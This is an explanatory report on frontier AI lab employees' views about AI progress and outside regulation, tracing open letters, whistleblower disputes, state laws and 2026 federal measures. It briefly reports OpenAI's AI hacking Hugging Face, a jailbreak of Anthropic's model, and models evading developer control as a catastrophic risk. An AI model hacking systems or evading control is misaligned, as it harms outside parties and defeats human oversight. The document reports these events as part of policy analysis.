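# What researchers at leading AI companies think about the pace of AI and about regulation from outside the United States

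## Who builds the most capable AI, and who regulates it?

Frontier AI companies, or labs, train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text, code and images and can then reason, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The five that matter most to this subject are all American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. During 2026, a growing number of their employees said publicly that the technology was improving faster than anyone could make it safe, and some asked governments to slow it down. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) describes a week in September when such warnings, from both resigning and current employees, dominated the world's news. How many of their colleagues agree and which governments they want to act are separate questions, though commentators often treat them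 as one.

### The companies and the people in them

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021; it makes the Claude models, and Dario Amodei is its chief executive. Google does most of its frontier AI work at Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and now chairs. DeepMind is based in London, so some of the American company's researchers work in Britain. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook. Elon Musk founded xAI, which is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

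People at these companies do different jobs. Capability researchers try to make models more capable through new training methods, better data or larger training runs. Safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities and study how to keep the models under control. Engineers build and run the software and computing clusters that both groups depend on. Policy staff draft the company's positions on regulation and talk to legislators. Executives decide what to train and when to release it.

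A safety researcher's warning is good evidence of what safety researchers think but weaker evidence of what capability researchers think, since many people chose safety work because the risks worried them. Ordinary staff, senior scientists and chief executives also have different information and different things to lose, and they do not always agree. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI brushed aside staff concerns about the security of its models. Months later, OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models. According to the emails behind the Times report, executives had pressed for faster testing.

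### Capability, alignment and the research loop

Capability progress is growth in what AI models can do, as distinct from growth in their safety or in how many people use them. For example, Mythos, a model that Anthropic released only to a restricted group in April 2026, could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems without human help. That is a large gain in capability, but it does not by itself show whether the model will look for vulnerabilities only where its users want it to.

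Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Much of the argument about pace concerns whether alignment is keeping up with capability. Staff who want a slowdown generally think AI systems' capabilities are growing faster than the ability to align those systems, or even to check whether they are aligned.

Automated AI research makes that comparison more pressing. In this kind of research, AI systems design, run and analyse the experiments that produce better AI, work that human researchers used to do. If a lab's current model speeds up the research that leads to its next model, and that model speeds it up further, the result is recursive self-improvement. This process won't necessarily keep accelerating, because experiments need computing power and time, and a model that writes code quickly may still choose poor experiments. But if it does accelerate,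 people will have less time to examine each generation of models before it helps build the next.

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei has suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to develop the next one. This is a form of pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast capabilities advance across all the leading developers, without necessarily stopping them.

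### What "external regulation" can mean

When a lab employee asks for external regulation, the request could mean any of the following.

- **Outside regulation**: binding rules that a body independent of the company sets and enforces, in any country. A federal agency in Washington would qualify.
- **Non-US regulation**: rules made by another country, or by the European Union, that bind American companies operating there.
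- **International regulation**: rules or inspections that states agree between themselves, whether or not the United States leads.

A person can strongly support outside regulation of AI companies without wanting Brussels to write it, a distinction that headlines about the chief executives' proposals can easily obscure. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all published plans for regulating frontier AI within five weeks in the summer of 2026. Amodei proposed a federal body modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft, with the power to block model releases from the day it begins operating. Hassabis based his plan on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under federal oversight. His plan would start with voluntary reviews that could later become mandatory for selling a model. Altman proposed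 a US-led forum, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the world's nuclear inspectorate, that would certify countries as well as companies.

Only Altman's plan is mainly international, and it too would have the United States lead. According to Axios, all three men wanted the United States, not rival national regimes, to set the terms. It was therefore fair to say that AI leaders were calling for regulation that summer, but not that they were calling for foreign regulation. An employee's signature on a demand for independent oversight is likewise evidence of support for regulation from outside the company, but it isn't, by itself, evidence of the employee's views on regulation by Europe or Britain.

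The European Union's AI Act already sets binding rules for the most capable models. Britain has none, though its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on human control of AI.

### Washington's voluntary rules

As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier models. On December 2, VandeHei and Allen described the situation as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

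President Donald Trump's administration deliberately turned towards deregulation from the start of his second term, aiming to beat China in AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Mythos made that policy less certain. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which powerful models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe".

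The order that Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was much milder. Under it, agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. All of this is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

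The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so the order does not directly cover recursive self-improvement. A model that could take over most of a lab's research but was no better at hacking than its predecessors would not meet the threshold.

Outsiders also cannot check how the scheme works. Officials finished the detailed framework in August, but it was still secret on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on October 13 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Some details leaked, including a planned exemption for lower-cost "open" models, reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Separately, according to a list CSIS compiled in June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI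 and Microsoft to evaluate their models before release. Meta is not on the list.

### The summer's improvised restrictions

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government issued a mandatory export-control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the apparent trigger was a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Transformer criticized officials for applying no formal test or agreed threshold, and for acting only after customers were already using the model. Because the administration had bad relations with Anthropic, it was also hard to tell whether the ban was a safety measure or a punishment.

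The directive's legal basis was also awkward. It appears to have relied on a part of export law that treats some disclosures to foreigners as exports even when they happen inside the country, which was a strained fit according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Officials could in principle have put the models on the list of controlled items, but the category for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was to come from a Biden-era rule that Trump's Commerce Department rescinded in May 2025.

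Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that under pressure from the administration it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such moves could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats these restrictions as licensing in practice. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer who had predicted such a system when Trump signed the order sees the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. A legal analysis in Just Security argues that any real permit requirement would quickly fail in court without a statute behind it. These views can both be right, because when a company goes along with an informal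 request, a court has no rule to strike down.

More important for the pace of AI, both interventions restricted access to finished models but didn't stop any lab from training the next one. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly released newer, stronger models.

### The September accord

On September 29 all five frontier companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories: Trump, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

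The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. According to Duball, the controls are to cover both the capabilities and the alignment of models. Trump called the deal "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it, but nobody announced a means of enforcement. These external audits fall short of outside regulation because no public body can compel a company that ignores the audit to act. The text says that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Zuckerberg called the deal a start, and Amodei said the way to deal with the risks was "still under discussion".

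The administration has shown little interest in going further. After Amodei asked Congress on November 30 for mandatory audits and a government power to block training or releases, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed the plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that a firm making many small custom models cannot. This objection has force against rules that apply to everyone, but less against rules with a high size threshold, like those the states have written.

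### California, New York and the fight over preemption

The binding American rules on frontier AI safety come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has approved a similar law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts January 1, 2027 | Starts in 2027 |
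| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Audit by an outside party | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

The last row matters to anyone inside a lab who is thinking of speaking up. The entries on audits and whistleblowers follow CSIS's comparison.

New York's AI safety law, part of the state's business code, is narrowly targeted. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include help with weapons of mass destruction and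 cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. They also include loss of control, until recently a topic for specialists, which the act describes as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Developers must report a critical safety incident to New York within 72 hours, though the state's public records law will not apply to the reports. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). For a company at the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of a year's sales. The state opened registration on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. The first dispute over California's law came in September, when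 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it, as Kahn notes.

These state laws mainly require developers to disclose their precautions. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer laws includes that requirement. CSIS interprets this as strict proposals failing while modest ones that match existing industry practice passed. If so, the state laws make the labs more open about their precautions but do little to slow them down.

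The administration and its allies have tried in several ways to preempt even these state laws, meaning to override them with a federal law on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws and dropped it. That December Trump ordered a task force to be set up to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would displace the state rules. The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, according to the law firm Pillsbury, although the Colorado law deals with discrimination by algorithms and not with frontier safety.

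Supporters of preemption say that companies cannot sensibly comply with fifty different sets of state rules. CSIS agrees that the patchwork is a problem but would base a federal law on what the states have tried. The main disagreement is over what would replace the state laws. A bipartisan House draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would suspend some of them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft, described in September in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), would also override state laws but offers more in exchange, placing a legal duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models.

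Congress has passed neither, so the state laws remain in force for now. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation, which seems inconsistent with the White House's request in March. Most likely, the administration wants a law that removes state rules but not one that adds federal ones. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the technology had already "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI.

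## How did concern inside the labs become public before 2026?

Between 2023 and 2025, employees of frontier AI companies went from signing general warnings alongside their chief executives to backing laws their employers opposed. The most detailed criticism came from former employees, mainly of OpenAI.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

On March 22, 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quoted OpenAI's own remark that developers might "at some point" need to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models, and said that point had arrived. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not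 quickly agree to one. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

The letter eventually collected 31,810 signatures, but very few came from inside the labs. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* reports that the first 1,125 signers included three researchers at DeepMind, one developer at Google and nobody at OpenAI. Musk signed a few months before he announced xAI. OpenAI and Google had no immediate comment. In *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023), an Anthropic spokesperson said it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety, but did not agree to stop.

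The missing signatures are hard to interpret. Lab employees may have thought a pause unnecessary or unworkable, or thought it unwise to endorse one in public. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who opposed the letter, wrote on Twitter that a moratorium could not work without government enforcement, and that governments pausing technologies they don't understand would be "awful innovation policy".

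Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. On May 30, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by Hinton and others. The one-sentence statement called for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

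This time the labs' leaders took part. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. Several senior scientists also signed, including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. A few well-known experts saw the statement before it reached the labs, where some ordinary employees then added their names. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had not signed, and *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers' post announcing the release, mentioned executives from Microsoft and Google "but notably not Meta".

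The statement could attract chief executives partly because it required nothing of them. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023) notes that the new statement avoided this problem by leaving out the pause. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private.

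The most specific requests for regulation from inside the labs that spring came from OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, rather than from staff. He told a Senate committee that the risks warranted government intervention, and he supported licensing the makers of the largest models. He and two other OpenAI executives also proposed an international safety body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea he returned to in 2026.

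### The 2023 governance survey

While the two statements were circulating, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, surveyed experts on what labs should do in practice. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people to respond between April 26 and May 8. They received 51 replies, 25 from people at labs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that equals or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Respondents rated 50 proposed practices from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

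Forty-nine of the 50 practices had majority support. Ninety-eight per cent of respondents supported third-party audits of models, and the same share supported testing models for dangerous capabilities. Lab respondents supported the practices more strongly overall, with an average score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia.

They seemed less keen on the items that would have cost labs some of their freedom:

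| Proposed practice | Lab respondents | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Notify a suitable government body before deploying a powerful model | 0.5 | 1.5 (academia), 1.0 (civil society) |
| Don't deploy models far more capable than any existing one | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The last row, which is the closest to the question of pace, shows the opposite pattern. None of these differences was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 25 lab respondents and 13 in each of the other two groups, so they are hints at most.

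A bigger problem is that Schuett and colleagues deliberately chose people with a record in AI safety and governance, and acknowledged that they probably favoured people they knew. *New Survey*, their summary of the results, lists the 33 participants who agreed to be named. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic, and none at OpenAI or Meta. The survey is therefore good evidence that safety and governance specialists at labs, and at DeepMind in particular, supported outside audits in 2023. It provides very little evidence about the views of the engineers and capability researchers who made up most of the workforce. The questions also concerned what labs "should" do, and someone can think a company should commission an audit without wanting a law that requires one.

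### OpenAI's staff back Altman, and others talk privately

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI staffers responsible for safety are jumping ship* reports that 738 of the company's 770 employees signed a letter asking for his return. Sutskever, who had helped to remove him, signed too, and Altman was soon back in charge. Employees had reasons to sign other than their views on AI safety, since the board had explained itself badly and they stood to make a great deal of money from a planned sale of shares. Even so, the signatures are some evidence against the view that most of OpenAI's staff were privately alarmed at how Altman ran the company.

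Some people at the labs were alarmed. In March 2024, Gladstone AI published a study of the security risks of advanced AI, commissioned by the US State Department. Gladstone's researchers had spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, describes what some of them said in private. One person blamed their lab's "lax approach to safety" on its wish not to slow down. Another feared that their lab could not contain an AGI, even though it expected to build one soon. A person with direct knowledge of one lab said it was gaming its safety evaluations by tuning models to pass tests whose questions it knew in advance.

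Gladstone reported that many technical staff thought their labs' security could not withstand a sustained attempt by a sophisticated attacker to steal their models. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of these people had considered speaking publicly but expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they did.

That is a good reason for anonymity, but anonymity leaves readers with little to check. Gladstone named neither the individuals nor their companies, so readers can't tell whether the lab with the lax approach is also the one with the weak containment, and nobody outside can ask either to respond. The 200 experts were not all lab employees, so the figure isn't a count of worried staff. Harris described the project as "a de-facto clearing house for the concerns of frontier researchers" who doubted their companies' course. Such a project will mostly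 attract people who have concerns, so the study shows that serious worries existed inside the labs in early 2024 but not how common they were.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned within days of each other. The team worked on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. In posts that Fortune (2024) quotes, Leike described a long disagreement with OpenAI's leadership over "the company's core priorities" and said the company was long overdue in taking the implications of AGI seriously. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, but a later Fortune investigation found that the team never received that share. Sutskever, however, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial".

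Friendly farewells from departing OpenAI employees were weak evidence of their views at the time, because the company asked them to sign a restrictive exit agreement. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, found that the agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which could be worth millions of dollars.

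The equity terms came to light because Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, refused to sign them. *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes him as the first departing employee to refuse. Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. His claim not to have known looks doubtful, because Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that leaked documents containing the terms carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives.

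On May 23 OpenAI apologised and told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from their promises not to criticise it, except where the promise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Mowshowitz thought the company still had plenty of leverage. Its shares were not publicly traded, so former employees generally needed its permission to sell them, and it could exclude critics from the next sale.

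Because of the affair, the silence of former OpenAI staff before May 2024 is not evidence that they were satisfied. It doesn't show that they were unhappy either, and in June 2024 Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* judged that most current employees seemed content.

### "Right to Warn"

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of the five current employees, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name and the four at OpenAI signed anonymously.

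The signers warned of harms ranging from worsening inequality to loss of control over AI systems, which they thought could end in human extinction. Their central argument was that companies know far more than anyone else about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work, and have little obligation to share that information. Without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold a company to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but much of what worried the signers was legal.

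They asked the companies for four commitments: 

- to stop banning or punishing criticism related to risk;
- to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- to let staff raise concerns openly, so long as they protected trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who made confidential information public after other routes had failed.

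All four were voluntary, yet the signers themselves believed that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". If they are right, a company's promise to tolerate criticism holds only as long as the company is willing to keep it. Kokotajlo, one of the signers, had already lost faith in that kind of promise. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reports that he had joined OpenAI expecting it to invest more in safety research as its systems became more capable, and resigned when he concluded that it would not.

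### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 the critics had a California bill to support. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to test them for the ability to cause severe harm, publish a safety protocol and be able to shut them down. It would also have protected employees who reported serious dangers to the state's attorney general.

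On August 22, two of the "Right to Warn" signers wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in favour of the bill. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024) argued that the bill mostly required things that OpenAI and its rivals had already promised the White House and an international summit in Seoul. It added a duty to show the public that they were keeping those promises, and consequences if they weren't. The two also pointed to "a major security breach" at OpenAI, which lends some support to what Gladstone's unnamed sources had said about security. They accused Altman of calling for regulation only until "actual regulation is on the table". OpenAI called this a "mischaracterization of our position", according to Digital Trends' *Former OpenAI researchers call out company regulatory hypocrisy*.

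OpenAI had said that the bill would slow innovation and drive developers out of California. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI had made similar threats about the European Union's AI Act but had not left Europe. They added that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based, so moving out of the state would not exempt a developer from it.

Current employees joined in on September 9. Their public statement called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harms, such as attacks on critical infrastructure or easier access to biological weapons. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that about 120 current and former staff signed. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives the figure as 113 and quotes the San Francisco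 Standard's finding that 37 of the signers worked at companies that opposed the bill.

| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Current staff among the signers |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Opposed | 19, all at Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI | Opposed | 15 |
| Meta | Opposed | 3 |
| Anthropic | Favourable after amendments | Included co-founder Chris Olah |
| xAI | Supported | Included head of legal Rob Keele |

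The company positions in the table come from *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a retrospective by a supporter of the bill. The retrospective treats the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta as proof that the bill was not an attempt at regulatory capture. Their opposition is decent evidence but not proof, since two other large labs were in favour. Anthropic's position was also more mixed than the table suggests. Amodei wrote in August that parts of the amended bill were still "concerning or ambiguous", and The Nation (2024) notes that Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, belonged to TechNet, a trade group that was lobbying against the bill.

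The 37 matter most to the history of staff opinion because they publicly contradicted their employers about a specific bill awaiting the governor's signature. People at the labs had signed warnings before, including the extinction statement, but their chief executives had backed that one. Few employees signed this time. The 15 from OpenAI were equal to about 2 per cent of the 770 people it had employed the previous November, and the company had grown since.

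Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, after an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry, according to Brice (2024) in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Saunders and Kokotajlo's argument reappeared in Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which is now in force. A California State Senate press release presented SB 53 as a way to "codify" the safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntarily.

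### Departures over the pace of AI

People kept leaving OpenAI after the veto, and some of their reasons now went beyond the company. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for it.

In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced on X that he had left the previous November. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He argued that no lab had solved alignment, and that the faster the labs raced, the less likely anyone was to solve it in time. In his view, even a lab that wanted to be careful would face rivals willing to cut corners, which pushed them all to speed up. Adler hoped that labs would be candid about the safety regulation needed to stop this.

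Leike had criticized one company's priorities, which better management could in principle have fixed. If Adler was right that the problem was competition between labs, better management at OpenAI would not have been enough. The 2023 pause letter had also warned of a race, but almost nobody at a lab had signed it.

Altman was moving in the opposite direction. In 2023 he urged senators to require federal licences and external audits. By 2025 he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025).

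Few current employees were yet willing to sign a demand for binding limits. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind, four of OpenAI and none of Meta or xAI signed an autumn 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

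## How fast do lab researchers think AI is advancing?

When lab researchers say that AI is moving fast, they may mean that models are improving quickly now, that models will improve even faster once AI does most of the research, or that progress is too fast for people to handle safely. A researcher can hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, one researcher may think progress has doubled in speed and be delighted, while another expects slow progress but still finds it too fast because progress on alignment is even slower. Most sources measure only one or two of these beliefs, and many sources cover companies or their leaders rather than ordinary staff.

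### Interviews about automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on researchers' expectations. It is based on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, nine were academics and five came from other companies or nonprofits. The questions covered how AI would change AI research, whether an "intelligence explosion" would follow (in which AI repeatedly improves itself, faster each time and eventually without people) and how worried the researchers were. The study doesn't estimate how fast AI was improving at the time.

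Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at writing code, then handles parts of research projects, and eventually runs whole projects by itself. Researchers at frontier labs mostly thought that steady improvement of existing methods would be enough to get there, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student argued that current language models could not produce the ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those are. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews.

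Lab researchers did not share a single view of how fast AI would advance. One assumed, for planning purposes, that the length of task AI can complete would keep doubling every four months, and thought that tasks taking a person 40 hours were about five doublings away. On that assumption, AI would be able to complete them around the spring of 2027. Another researcher rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff and expected gradual change that people could watch as it happened.

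The researchers agreed more about AI's dangers. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen raised the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. This is the study's closest measure of how many think progress is, or will be, too fast.

None of these figures is a reliable estimate for lab staff in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about 14 per cent agreed to take part. They found seven participants by searching the literature for terms such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through recommendations and contacts at a training programme for AI safety researchers. People who have written about an intelligence explosion, or whose friends have, are more likely than most to take one seriously. A single author drew up the categories for the answers, and Anthropic's Claude sorted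 participants into them for the charts. Only seven participants were current lab researchers, so one person changing their mind would move the lab results by 14 percentage points. The contrast between labs and academia is more believable than any of the percentages, because participants on both sides described it.

### Staff estimates of AI's effect on their own work

Anthropic has used its employees' opinions to help decide how dangerous a model is. In February 2026 it had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff and concluded that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the argument and found it inadequate. It thought the survey provided little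 evidence about the level of risk, and criticised the small sample, the framing and the granularity of the questions.

The survey is also a poor measure of speed, because a model can double a researcher's output without being able to do the whole job. The question also put employees in an awkward position, because a "yes" would have undermined Anthropic's case that the risk was low.

Staff can also overestimate what a model has done. After Anthropic began using Mythos internally, employees made several specific claims that the model had independently made a major research contribution. The company followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than or different from what people had first thought. In some cases that looked like discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic noted that it had checked only positive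 claims, so it might have missed cases where staff gave the model too little credit.

METR produced a stronger estimate of current speed. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

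Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated growth on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, also with substantial uncertainty.

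AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that this applied only to well-specified tasks. The restriction matters because AI training works best on tasks with a clear test of success, which much of research lacks.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

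OpenAI published a good deal of data on the intern. By mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been less than the total time people worked. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them on average than at any time since tracking began in January 2025.

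Most of these figures measure effort rather than results, and an agent that runs all night may achieve nothing. OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power since 2025, which would have raised the number of experiments even without agents. The success rates are more informative, and they generally rose between January and July. But an AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced.

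OpenAI acknowledged much of this and expected overall progress to grow more slowly than the usage figures. But it said the data fitted "the broader impression many of us have internally" that agents were meaningfully speeding up research. OpenAI gave no figures for how many staff had this impression or how large they thought the effect was.

Some reports exaggerated the smaller pieces of evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now did much of that work. According to OpenAI, several teams had noticed falling attendance, but only one had stopped the sessions.

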